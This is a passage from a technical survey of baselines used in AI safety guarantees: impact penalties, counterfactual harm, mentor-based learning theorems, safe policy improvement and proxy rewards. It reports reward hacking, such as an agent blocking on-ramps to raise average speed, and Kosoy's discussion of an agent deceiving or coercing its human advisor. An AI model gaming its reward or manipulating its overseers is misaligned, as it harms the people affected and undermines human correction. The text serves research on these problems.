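They suggest using a causal model of the environment to identify the consequences of reaching the goal, and forbidding the agent from interfering with those consequences while letting it undo everything else. This would distinguish the vase case from the door case, if someone can supply the causal model. They leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a distinct goal.

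### Environments where every action has a large effect

In a chaotic environment, a small disturbance can grow until the whole state is different. An agent that crosses a room slightly alters the air, and weeks later the weather may differ from what it would have been. Almost every action then has an enormous impact when measured against either inaction baseline. Lindner and colleagues argue that either the agent will do nothing or there will be too little protection against side effects.

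A numerical example shows why adjusting λ may not help. Suppose the task is worth 10 points, and any movement causes a deviation of 100 through its effect on the weather. Breaking a vase adds a further deviation of 1, and walking around the vase loses 0.5 points because it takes longer. The agent attempts the task only if 100λ is less than 10, which means λ must be below 0.1. It walks around the vase only if λ is above 0.5, so no value of λ makes it do the task without breaking the vase. In a calm environment, where movement alone causes no deviation, any λ between 0.5 and 10 would work for the same task.

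Even when a good value of λ exists, the designer may miss it. Lindner and colleagues describe the common practice of starting with a large λ and reducing it until the agent behaves well. If the useful range is narrow, one reduction can turn an agent that does nothing into one that causes damage. They also expect the problem to get worse as agents become better at predicting the detailed consequences of their actions.

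One remedy is to describe the world in less detail, so that the measure ignores most differences in the weather. But a small cause could still produce a hurricane that appears in even the coarsest description. Another remedy, which Lindner and colleagues take from Armstrong and Levinstein, is to compare the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over everything outside the agent's control. If a storm is equally likely whether or not the agent moves, moving incurs no penalty for storms.

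But averaging can hide damage. An appendix to the 2020 paper describes a person who has a 10% chance of walking into a room and knocking over a vase. The agent should neither interfere with the person in those cases nor break the vase in the other 90%. If it instead always stops the person but breaks the vase itself in one in nine of the remaining cases, the vase still breaks 10% of the time, so comparing that probability shows no difference. Krakovna and colleagues therefore want to compare the agent's outcome with what would have happened on that occasion, with the same chance events. They don't know how to do this outside a simulator. In a chaotic environment, this exact comparison also makes every action appear to have an enormous effect.

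### When doing nothing is dangerous

Lindner and colleagues argue that inaction is often unacceptable, contrary to what all of these examples assume. Stopping is safe for a cleaning robot but not for a system that has to control something continuously. If software driving a car on a motorway does nothing, the car will probably crash. The stepwise baseline is especially vulnerable because it assumes the agent does nothing at whatever moment it has reached. The baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start is also unsafe if the agent takes over from a human while the car is moving.

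An unsafe baseline also makes the penalty less useful, as Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed in 2018. On a winding road, a car will crash soon after its software stops acting. If the software spills the passenger's coffee, it incurs no penalty, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash. Comparing imagined futures doesn't solve this, because the car crashes at almost the same time whether the software does nothing now or makes one more movement first. The penalty therefore reflects very little of what the software does to anything that a crash would destroy.

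The baseline can also favor harm, which is worse than failing to penalize it. Suppose the software takes over a car at speed, the baseline is inaction from that moment, and d counts gains as well as losses. A few seconds later, the baseline state is a wrecked car, so every further second on the road counts as a deviation. With a large enough λ, crashing gets the best score, for the same reason that the agent in the earlier example breaks the vase.

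An obvious fix is to replace inaction with a safer default, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues suggest this but say such a default is hard to define without reference to a particular task. Lindner and colleagues consider having experts design a policy known to be safe. This takes time and isn't always feasible, so they consider the problem open and say researchers must solve it before using impact penalties for continuous control.

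The two groups also disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues say it should represent a safe policy. The 2020 paper says it represents what happens by default, "rather than a safe course of action", and that bad outcomes of the default don't count as side effects because the agent doesn't cause them. This argument is reasonable for the sushi, which the customer would have eaten if the agent had never existed. It is much less convincing for a moving car, which would crash because the software had taken control and then stopped steering. In the coffee example, the unsafe default fails even to separate the agent's effects from everything else, since the software did spill the coffee.

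Inaction can also be harmful when the agent had no part in creating the danger. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a small simulated world where a person is trapped in a vat. An agent trained only to reach its goal freed the person in 98.7% of episodes because it smashed the vat to take a shortcut. Adding a penalty for side effects reduced that rate to 0.3%.

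Later definitions avoid an unsafe no-op either by letting the designer choose the default or by comparing the agent's effects with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. Neither approach provides a way to stop a moving car safely.

### The world without the agent

Marklund and colleagues use the world without the agent as the zero point for measuring performance. Their baseline value is

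V_none = E[ r*(s₁) + γr*(s₂) + γ²r*(s₃) + … ],

where r* is the designer's true reward function and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow if nobody deploys the agent. People continue to act in this world. The average covers the designer's uncertainty about how the world works, and also about what they would write down if they had time to specify their own preferences fully.

Performance below V_none is detrimental, but it may be only slightly so. To measure how bad it is, Marklund and colleagues introduce a second reference point, called orthogonal value, which is what the designer would get from a sequence of states that has nothing to do with their preferences. Formally, the sequence is independent of r* and comes from the probability distribution that takes the shortest computer program to describe. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

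V ≤ η V_orth + (1 − η) V_none.

This means that the agent has destroyed at least a fraction η of the difference between the two reference points.

They explain the idea with the computer game Minecraft, in which players build cities out of blocks. One very short program fills the world with random blocks, and another fills it with air. Neither produces the parks and buildings the designer wants, because describing those would take more code. Orthogonal value therefore corresponds to losing everything people have built, which is still much better than the worst case. A designer terrified of spiders would prefer random blocks to a city of giant spiders, which neither short program is likely to build.

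The numerical example is a grid of 48 by 48 squares whose edges wrap around. Reward is highest near one randomly placed square and lowest near another. Because both squares are equally likely to be anywhere, any sequence of positions chosen without knowing where they are has an average reward of zero, so V_orth is 0. The world starts fairly near the good square, and this starting position represents the results of past human effort. Without an agent, the world moves one square closer with probability 80% at each step and otherwise stays put, until it reaches the good square. With γ = 0.9, staying at the starting position forever is worth about 4.1 and the expected improvement adds about 3.7, so V_none is about 7.8.

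These numbers imply that an agent can be quite catastrophic without damaging anything that already exists. An agent that froze the world in its starting state would have a performance of 4.1. It would destroy 3.7 of the 7.8 points, making it 0.47-catastrophic. An ordinary impact penalty with the starting state as its baseline would measure no deviation.

The definition also applies to averages. An agent that always loses a tenth of the difference is 0.1-catastrophic, and so is one that leaves the world as it would have been without the agent nine times out of ten and wipes out everything on the tenth. A cautious designer might regard the second agent as much worse.

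Marklund and colleagues concede that the baseline value can be below the orthogonal value, though they call such examples contrived. In the grid, this would happen if the world started near the bad square and human activity tended to make things worse. The definition stops making sense in such cases. If V_none were −5 and V_orth were 0, the threshold for η = 0.5 would be −2.5. An agent that raised the value from −5 to −3 would count as 0.5-catastrophic, and so would the choice not to deploy any agent.

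In a world as complicated as Minecraft, this reversal seems unlikely, because even a burning city is closer to what people want than random blocks are. A more common problem is that the world without the agent may be bad but still better than the orthogonal one. In that case, an agent that does slightly less harm than a hospital's bad doctors counts as beneficial, which is also a weakness of relative guarantees.

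### Definitions of harm that need a default

Average performance doesn't say whether the system harmed a particular person. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the most widely accepted philosophical account, which says that an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. They replace "without it" with a default action ā, because the natural comparison varies. For a medicine it may be a placebo, and for a negligent medical decision it may be standard clinical practice. The expected harm and benefit of action a are

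h(a) = E[ max(0, U(ā) − U(a)) ] and b(a) = E[ max(0, U(a) − U(ā)) ],

where U(a) and U(ā) are how well the same person would do under each action. Subtracting one from the other gives

E[U(a)] − E[U(ā)] = b(a) − h(a).

A relative guarantee limits only this difference, not the harm itself.

Their example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so both have a survival rate of 80%. With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 harms nobody, because it never kills a patient who would have lived. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, since half of the 20% it kills would have survived untreated.

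Changing the default to standard care changes the number of people harmed. The table gives the number harmed per 1,000 patients when treatment 1 or treatment 2 is the standard. It assumes that a patient's response to treatment 2 is independent of how that patient would fare untreated or under treatment 1.

| What the system does | Survivors | Harmed if the default is no treatment | Harmed if the default is treatment 1 | Harmed if the default is treatment 2 |
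|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no treatment | 500 | 0 | 300 | 400 |
| Gives treatment 1 | 800 | 0 | 0 | 160 |
| Gives treatment 2 | 800 | 100 | 160 | 0 |

Treatment 2 kills 200 patients. Of these, 100 would have survived untreated, so they count as harmed if the default is no treatment. Another 60 would have died untreated but survived with treatment 1, so they count as harmed only if treatment 1 is the default. The other 40 would have died under either of those defaults. If treatment 2 is the default, none of the 200 count as harmed, because they received the default.

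The zeros in the table follow from the definition, since no action can do worse than itself. If the default is no treatment, a system that withholds treatment from everyone counts as causing no harm, even though 300 more patients die than under either treatment. If treatment 2 is standard care, replacing it with treatment 1 counts as harming 160 patients in every 1,000.

The choice of default affects what a cautious system does. Richens and colleagues propose maximizing U − λh, where λ now measures aversion to harm. With λ = 1 and no treatment as the default, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. With treatment 2 as the default, treatment 1 scores 0.64 and treatment 2 scores 0.8, so the system keeps giving the treatment that kills one patient in five. If treatment 2 were the only one available and the default were no treatment, a system with λ above 3 would leave everyone untreated.

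Calculating h also requires knowledge that outcome data don't contain, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. If 50% survive untreated and 80% survive with treatment, the share of patients harmed by the treatment could be anything from zero to 20%. Richens and colleagues assume a complete causal model in their main results, and discuss how to set upper limits on harm without one.

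*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of utility instead of a default action. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome whose utility is below that level and an alternative would have led to a better outcome. A failure to act can be a cause, so inaction can be harmful. The paper's example is a person who promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't.

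Richens and colleagues use a formal theory of causation because simply comparing an action's outcome with that of doing nothing can miss harm. In one example, a military drone bombs a refugee camp after mistaking it for a nearby rebel camp. The rebels were about to kill all the refugees, so the refugees are no worse off than if the drone had done nothing, yet the drone clearly killed them. The theory is designed to handle such cases, in which one cause acts before another can. The spilled coffee is another example, since the software spills it before the crash would have. Richens and colleagues also provide a more elaborate definition for complicated cases.

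Beckers and colleagues also discuss a car that detects a stationary vehicle 8 seconds ahead. Its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him, but doing nothing would have injured both him and the other driver much more severely. If the default is the utility Bob would have had after the collision, the car didn't harm him. If the default is arriving uninjured, the car may have harmed him, but he also has to identify a better alternative. Bob claims that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back. Whether the car harmed him then depends partly on whether he could have done this.

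They accept that people will disagree about the default, and consider this a strength of the definition because it makes clear what a dispute is about. For example, an AI system that reads brain scans may be more accurate than doctors overall and still miss an operable tumour that a doctor would probably have found. If the patient dies, the family will compare the outcome with a doctor's diagnosis. The hospital may reply that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other possible outcomes under that policy. Both sides can agree on every medical fact and still disagree about whether the system harmed the patient, because they are using different defaults.

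## Theorems that fall back on a human

When a system has no safe way of doing nothing, it can hand the decision to a person. Several theorems study an agent that may ask a human, called a mentor or an advisor, to choose an action on its behalf. The mentor is the fallback and usually also the zero point, because most of these theorems compare the agent with the mentor making every decision. (That differs from Marklund and colleagues' world without the agent, where nobody has to supervise anything.)

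### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees try every behaviour and keep what works. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use a problem with two actions to show why this can fail. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. An agent that learns only by trial can't guarantee a good outcome, because it can't undo its first choice.

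Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove more broadly that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent guaranteed to approach the best possible value in every computable environment will end up "destroyed" or "incapacitated" with probability 1.

Learning theory usually avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake, or that someone regularly resets it. Another approach compares the agent with the best policy starting from the agent's current state. By that standard, an agent counts as optimal even after choosing the wrong action, if nothing it does afterwards makes any difference.

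### A pessimist that can ask

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine pessimism with a mentor. Their agent starts with a list of world models, which may be infinite. Each model predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. The agent gives each model a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. At every step it does three things:

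- It collects models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. If the probabilities are 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1%, and β is 0.9, it collects the first three.
- It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value across the collected models. Values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Call this worst-case value Y.
- It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates the value X that this mentor would get in this world. It asks the real mentor to act if X is greater than Y + Z, where Z is a random positive number, or if Y is zero.

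If Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, X is 0.7, and Y is 0.5, the agent has a 10% chance of asking the mentor. When it does ask, it is therefore usually because the mentor might earn more reward, and the protection against disaster comes mostly from the pessimism.

Cohen and Hutter's first result is that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, or arbitrarily close to it. The probability that the agent asks the mentor approaches zero. The proof assumes that the agent's list of world models includes the true world, and that a similar list of mentor models includes the mentor's policy. It does not assume that the mentor is skilled. But the result gives no rate, so there is no limit on how long the agent might take to catch up. It also compares the two policies from the situation the agent has already reached,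 so an agent that caused a permanent disaster on its first day could still satisfy it.

The second result limits that kind of damage. Let E be an event that has never happened. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)),

the agent never causes E for the first time, so E happens only if an action chosen by the mentor causes it. Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world model μ. To define c_E, consider a second model, μ_E, which makes the same predictions as μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The prior probability of μ_E is c_E times that of μ.

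As in Cohen, Bengio and colleagues' proof about imitators, data gathered before E happens can't change the relative probability of the two models. Here, though, the second model makes harmful actions look worthless rather than plausible. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E is always among the collected models, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another action or, if that value is zero for every action, asks the mentor.

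The designer doesn't have to describe E or even recognize it, but some program must be able to detect E within the computing limits that apply to the agent's world models. The required β can be extremely close to 1. If c_E is one in a thousand and w(μ) is one in a million, keeping the probability of failure below 1% requires β to be within 10⁻¹¹ of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model gains probability. If that model's probability reached 50%, β = 0.999995 would be enough. They offer no practical way to run such an agent with a rich set of models.

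Another of their examples shows how much the second result still leaves to the mentor. The mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward. For any β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. An observer would eventually become 99% sure that the coin was biased, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. Reaching that level of certainty is an unprecedented event, so if β is high enough, the mentor will probably make the choice that brings the observer to 99%. An agent can therefore create a situation in which the mentor's ordinary behaviour causes something unprecedented, so the mentor has to be trusted not to cause a catastrophe in situations like these too.

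### An advisor who is merely sane

Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning aims for nearly optimal performance and needs a better human advisor to achieve it. As MIRI announced in 2019, her algorithm has a regret bound even in an environment with traps and no resets, because it can occasionally delegate an action to the advisor.

An early version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumes an advisor who is more likely to choose the best action than any other. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* requires only that the advisor never take a catastrophic action and have some chance of taking a nearly optimal one. But it also requires the agent to observe rewards itself and the environment to have finitely many states.

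The agent repeatedly samples a hypothesis about the environment from its current beliefs and works out what to do if that hypothesis is true. It acts alone only if it is confident that the action is safe, and otherwise it may delegate to an advisor. Any action the advisor is known to take is safe, because the advisor never takes catastrophic ones. For example, suppose a doctor uses ten safe treatments and chooses the best one for 1% of patients. The agent can learn from the doctor that this treatment is safe, learn from the rewards that it is the best, and then give it to everyone.

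The merely sane advisor is still a demanding assumption. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* concedes that the assumption is unrealistic for humans and makes the theory unsuitable for studying AI systems meant to prevent catastrophes. If people could already avoid every catastrophe, they wouldn't need such a system.

In 2021 Kosoy proposed a more modest goal, which she called the Hippocratic principle. An AI system should not make things worse, in expectation under the user's own beliefs, than if the user handled them alone. The user is the baseline, so the principle does not require the user to be free of catastrophic mistakes. But it is a goal for designers, not a theorem about a particular algorithm. It also relies on the user's beliefs even when they are wrong. If a doctor wrongly believes that a drug is harmless, a system that prescribes it to everyone could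 satisfy the principle and still injure patients.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses no world models. The agent never observes rewards and learns only from a mentor's answers. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities. An agent that takes a 99.9% safe action 1,000 times has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's.

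The agent has to transfer what it learns between similar situations. Let m(x) be the mentor's action in situation x, and μ_t(x, a) the probability that action a avoids catastrophe there at step t. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that

|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

If the mentor has said what to do about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, the same action should be nearly as safe for a 3.1 mm spot.

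They first prove that this assumption isn't enough. If the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. For example, suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, a range divided into 1,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk of catastrophe, which rises to 1 in 2,000 at the section's middle. A separate coin toss for each section decides which action is safe, so asking about one section doesn't help the agent with the others. An agent that faces 100,000 decisions and asks 100 questions has to guess in at least 900 sections. It will be wrong in about half of them, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than one in 50,000.

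The positive result adds the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary settings, where no mistake is catastrophic. The algorithm finds policies in the class that agree with the mentor's answers, which limits the number of mistakes. It also checks each proposed action against the situations in which the mentor recommended it. If none of those is close enough to the current situation, the agent asks the mentor, which limits the harm from any single mistake. The agent also asks occasional random questions to keep learning.

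This result evaluates the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations. The 2025 follow-up, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, instead starts them in the same situation and lets each follow its own path. Under this comparison, an agent that takes the wrong action in the two-action problem loses nearly everything relative to a mentor who takes the right one. The proof splits the agent's loss into two parts, one from reaching worse situations than the mentor and one from acting worse in the situations it reaches. If R bounds the total irreversible damage, the total loss over T decisions is at most (T + 1)R, because each bit of damage can reduce the reward at every later step. Since R shrinks as T grows, the average loss per decision approaches zero.

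The table compares the results. T is the number of decisions and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The last two rows omit constants and logarithms.

| Method | What the mentor must be like | How often the agent asks | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent | Has a policy on the agent's list | Probability approaches zero, at an unknown rate | Eventually about as good as the mentor or better, and probably causes no unprecedented event |
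| Delegative reinforcement learning | Never catastrophic, sometimes nearly optimal | Share of decisions approaches zero | Average loss relative to the best policy approaches zero as the agent becomes more patient |
| Avoiding catastrophe (2024) | Fixed policy from a known class | At most T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) times | Total extra risk of at most T^(−1/(2n+1)) |
| Earning reward (2025) | Fixed policy from a known class | At most T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) times | Total loss relative to the mentor of at most T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

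The bounds in the last row improve very slowly when situations have many dimensions. After a million decisions, the share that need the mentor is at most about 3% with one dimension, 53% with ten and 93% with a hundred. With ten dimensions, halving the limit takes about four million times as many decisions. These are worst-case limits, and a real system might need much less help. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting from existing records would considerably reduce the number of questions. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it has to measure exactly how similar two situations are.

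A mentor who is 99.9% safe on each decision has about a one in 22,000 chance of making 10,000 decisions without a catastrophe. An agent that only matched this mentor would have no regret, but would almost certainly cause a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that applications without one may be better avoided.

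### What the theorems assume about the human

All of these theorems assume the mentor is available whenever the agent asks. They limit the total number of questions, or their long-run frequency, but not how many can arrive at once. Unfamiliar situations often affect many systems at the same time. If a fleet of cars encounters its first snowfall, every car may need help in the same minute, which would be a serious problem for a small team of remote operators.

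The theorems also assume that the mentor answers before anything else happens. Bob, the driver in Beckers and colleagues' example, needed 10 seconds to take over and had only 8. These theorems would treat him as having taken over in time. If the mentor is slow, the designer again has to find a safe default action for the agent to take while it waits.

The mentor must also be competent in the situations that the agent brings about. The 2025 paper goes furthest towards justifying this. It shows that the agent tends to end up in situations the mentor could also have reached, assuming that actions borrowed from similar situations have similar consequences. Cohen and Hutter's first result lacks this protection. If the agent creates a situation that the mentor can't handle, the mentor's value there is low and the agent can easily match it. Cohen and Hutter also distinguish asking a mentor to act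 from relying on one to intervene. A person who would never accidentally cause a complicated disaster might still fail to recognize an agent's first steps towards it.

Finally, the agent might influence the mentor. Plaut and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the mentor's policy is fixed, so the mentor never gets tired, loses practice or comes to trust the agent too much. This is a strong assumption when the agent asks for help less and less often, because a surgeon who operates once a year is unlikely to stay as good as one who operates every day. Cohen and Hutter allow the mentor's policy to depend on everything that has happened. But their guarantee then compares the agent with the mentor's current behavior, so the baseline gets worse if the mentor loses skill.

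Kosoy's theory allows for "corrupt" states, in which the advisor and the reward signal are no longer reliable. An agent that has deceived or coerced its advisor would be in such a state. The theorem still holds if the advisor never leads the agent into corrupt states and behaves sanely outside them. The human advisor can therefore be unreliable after being manipulated, but must be able to recognize and avoid the actions that would lead to a corrupt state.

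## Experiments that vary or remove the baseline

The theorems assume a known baseline that is good enough to fall back on. In a simulator, researchers can relax these assumptions by weakening the baseline, hiding it from the algorithm or removing it, and then score the result with a reward they wrote themselves. How much performance drops depends heavily on the amount of data. In experiments with language models, a baseline removed from the training objective usually remains elsewhere in the setup.

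### Less data, with and without a baseline

Nadjahi and colleagues ran an early comparison in 2019 on randomly generated problems with 50 situations and four actions, where reaching a distant goal earned 1 point. They varied the baseline's strength from 0.1 to 0.9, on a scale where 0 is choosing at random and 1 is the best possible policy.

Two of the tested methods use no baseline. One builds a model from the records and picks the policy that looks best. The other, RaMDP, is pessimistic and lowers the reward of each recorded action by an amount that shrinks as records accumulate. With a baseline of strength 0.9, these two had the highest average returns but did badly in their worst 1% of runs. SPIBB, which copies the baseline where records are thin, and Soft-SPIBB, which limits departures from it, did much better in their worst 1%. Soft-SPIBB beat SPIBB on both measures. Even its average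 over the worst 0.1% of runs fell slightly below the baseline only when the baseline had strength 0.9 and there were fewer than 20 recorded trajectories (complete attempts at the task).

RaMDP was also hard to tune. Once its penalty passed a certain strength, the agent stopped trying to reach the goal. A method that maximizes absolute worst-case value performed poorly too.

The good results with weak baselines are less impressive than they look. A method counts as safe here if it does no worse than the baseline, and almost any sensible policy can beat a baseline of strength 0.1. Nadjahi and colleagues also set Soft-SPIBB's budget to ε = 2, which is far too large for the method's bound to rule out any loss.

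### Hiding the behaviour policy

Both SPIBB methods need the baseline's probabilities, which are unknown if the records came from people. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) estimate them from the same records. In a small problem, the estimate is the fraction of times each action was taken in each situation.

They prove that this adds

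(2R_max/(1 − γ)) × √( (3|S||A| + 4 log(1/δ′)) / (2N) )

to the margin, where N is the number of trajectories, and raises the chance that the guarantee fails by 2δ′. No setting of the algorithm can reduce the extra term. As Simão and colleagues point out, it has to be this way. Otherwise we could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect to do at least as well as that policy. In a problem with 50 situations and four actions, with δ′ = 5%, 2,000 trajectories give an extra margin of 39% of the difference between the best and worst conceivable values. Reducing it to 5% takes about 122,000 trajectories.

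Both methods performed much better in tests than the bound suggests. On the random problems, with 250,000 runs per setting, they did slightly better on average with the estimated baseline than with the true one. Simão and colleagues think this is because errors in the estimate sometimes favour the best action, and when they favour a bad one, the algorithm can often avoid the situation where the error would matter.

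In their second, harder task, a simulated helicopter has to fly towards the far corner of a box without going too fast, and earns between −1 and 10 points. A neural network learns to copy the baseline from the records. The table gives results over 1,000 datasets of each size. "Beats baseline" is the share of learned policies that did better than the true baseline's average, and "1st percentile" is the score that 99% of policies exceeded.

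| Method | Beats baseline (3,000 records) | Average | 1st percentile | Beats baseline (10,000 records) | Average | 1st percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True baseline | – | 2.27 | 2.18 | – | 2.27 | 2.18 |
| Neural copy of baseline | 0.2% | 1.47 | 0.75 | 3.2% | 1.88 | 1.34 |
| SPIBB, true baseline | 92.8% | 2.85 | 1.90 | 99.2% | 3.34 | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, neural copy | 58.2% | 2.29 | 1.43 | 97.3% | 2.97 | 2.15 |
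| Soft-SPIBB, true baseline | 99.0% | 2.99 | 2.31 | 100% | 3.54 | 2.82 |
| Soft-SPIBB, neural copy | 76.0% | 2.48 | 1.71 | 99.6% | 3.30 | 2.47 |
| RaMDP, no baseline | 0.6% | 0.37 | −0.99 | 87.6% | 3.16 | 0.23 |
| Ordinary deep reinforcement learning | 0.1% | −0.77 | −1.00 | 7.6% | 0.25 | −1.00 |

With 10,000 records, pessimism without a baseline does well on average, even beating SPIBB with the neural copy, but its 1st percentile is 0.23, compared with 2.15 for SPIBB. It almost never beats the baseline with 3,000 records. Hiding the baseline hurts performance much less than removing it, though with 3,000 records it raises Soft-SPIBB's chance of falling short from 1% to 24%.

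The copy can perform poorly itself and still be useful, because an algorithm that may depart from its baseline where the data are good can correct many of the copy's mistakes. Simão and colleagues also tried a cruder copy based on similar recorded situations, which averaged only 1.22 with 3,000 records. Soft-SPIBB averaged 2.66 with this copy, higher than with the neural copy, although the 1st percentile of its results was lower, at 1.51.

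### A safety claim that failed

Two years later, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, showed that the Soft-SPIBB algorithms are not provably safe, contrary to the original claim. They designed provably safe versions, called Adv-Soft-SPIBB. They also found that the bounds for the provably safe algorithms become useful only with huge amounts of data. Another modification, which they describe as heuristic, performed best in their experiments on two benchmarks.

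Nadjahi and colleagues had already found that the single-round version of Soft-SPIBB, despite being covered by their stronger theorem, was no safer in tests than the version that repeats its updates. Its performance also fell behind as the data grew.

The original SPIBB bound shows how much data "huge" can mean. Before any credit for estimated improvement, its margin is

(4V_max/(1 − γ)) × √( (2/N) log( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ),

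where N is now the minimum number of records an action needs before SPIBB may change its probability. In the random problems, Simão and colleagues set this minimum to 7. With 50 situations, four actions and δ = 5%, the margin is then more than 14V_max, whatever the discount factor. To get it down to 5% of V_max with γ = 0.95, the minimum would have to be about 220 million records. SPIBB's good results in these tests are real, but they don't come from the theorem.

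### A no-op baseline in a changing world

Tests of impact penalties also started in very small worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder benchmark for side effects. It warned that existing impact measures needed further research before anyone could apply them to large environments that change on their own. The benchmark is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so disturbing a single cell can eventually destroy a large pattern.

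Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. This method penalizes an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to earn some other reward, compared with doing nothing. The other reward was a single one, generated at random. The agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest increase in computation. Turner and colleagues were surprised that one random reward was enough.

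The SafeLife results are some evidence against the view that any impact penalty must fail in a chaotic environment. The penalty measures what the agent can still achieve, so it doesn't necessarily penalize differences in the details of the grid. But doing nothing is harmless in SafeLife, because the patterns carry on without the agent. In Tong and colleagues' later simulation of a trapped person, doing nothing was no longer harmless, and the results were much worse.

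### Reward hacking measured from a base policy

In the SPIBB experiments, the reward was correct but the data were limited. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study the opposite problem, in which the agent can train in a simulator without limit but optimizes a proxy reward.

They start from how designers choose proxies. A designer imagines typical behaviour and picks a reward that tracks success under that behaviour. In traffic, for example, higher average speed usually goes with shorter journeys. To make this precise, let R be the true reward, R̃ the proxy and π₀ a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy is r-correlated with the true reward if

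E[ ((R̃ − m̃)/σ̃) × ((R − m)/σ) ] = r, with r greater than 0.

The average is over the situations and actions that π₀ encounters. Across these, the two rewards have means m̃ and m and standard deviations σ̃ and σ. The rewards can differ by any amount in situations that π₀ never reaches.

Laidlaw and colleagues then define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy:

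J(π, R) < J(π₀, R).

In the traffic simulator, an agent that controls a few cars learns to block the on-ramps. Average speed rises because the motorway flows freely, but the drivers on the ramps remain stuck. Human drivers rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation under human driving did not reveal this problem.

In this definition, the base policy determines both where the proxy must be accurate and how bad a result must be to count as hacking. As with any relative guarantee, a worse base policy makes the standard easier to meet.

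### How much a correlation can guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a relative guarantee from the correlation. Let p be the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, and t its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy. Let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancies, meaning the shares of time they spend in each situation taking each action. Then

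t ≥ ( p − √((1 − r²)χ²) ) / r,

provided that the new policy never goes where the base policy never goes.

This holds because the standardized proxy is the sum of r times the true reward and √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. Moving to the new policy can change the remainder's average by at most √χ². If the proxy's average rises by more than the remainder could account for, the true reward's average must have risen too.

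Suppose r = 0.6 and a policy gains one standard deviation of proxy reward. If the gain requires a divergence of 1.21, the true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.8 × 1.1)/0.6 = 0.2 standard deviations. If it requires a divergence of 4, the bound is −1, so the policy could be much worse than the base policy.

The guarantee can be positive only if p exceeds √(1 − r²) times √χ², and p can never exceed √χ². With r = 0.9, the policy needs at least 44% of the largest proxy gain possible for the distance it has moved. With r = 0.3, it needs 95%, so almost all of its movement must follow the proxy directly. Laidlaw and colleagues concede that optimizing the bound doesn't guarantee an improvement, but it lets a designer avoid provable losses because copying the base policy always gives a bound of zero.

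### Penalties on actions and on situations

The bound uses occupancies, while the KL penalty in ordinary chatbot training compares the probabilities of actions in each situation. The difference can be large when decisions come in sequence. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, an agent that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy's actions, but the small reductions add up and push the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the penalties that compare only actions can give a guarantee like theirs.

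They compared the penalties in five environments:

- In traffic control, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is based on total commuting time.
- In pandemic control, the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns.
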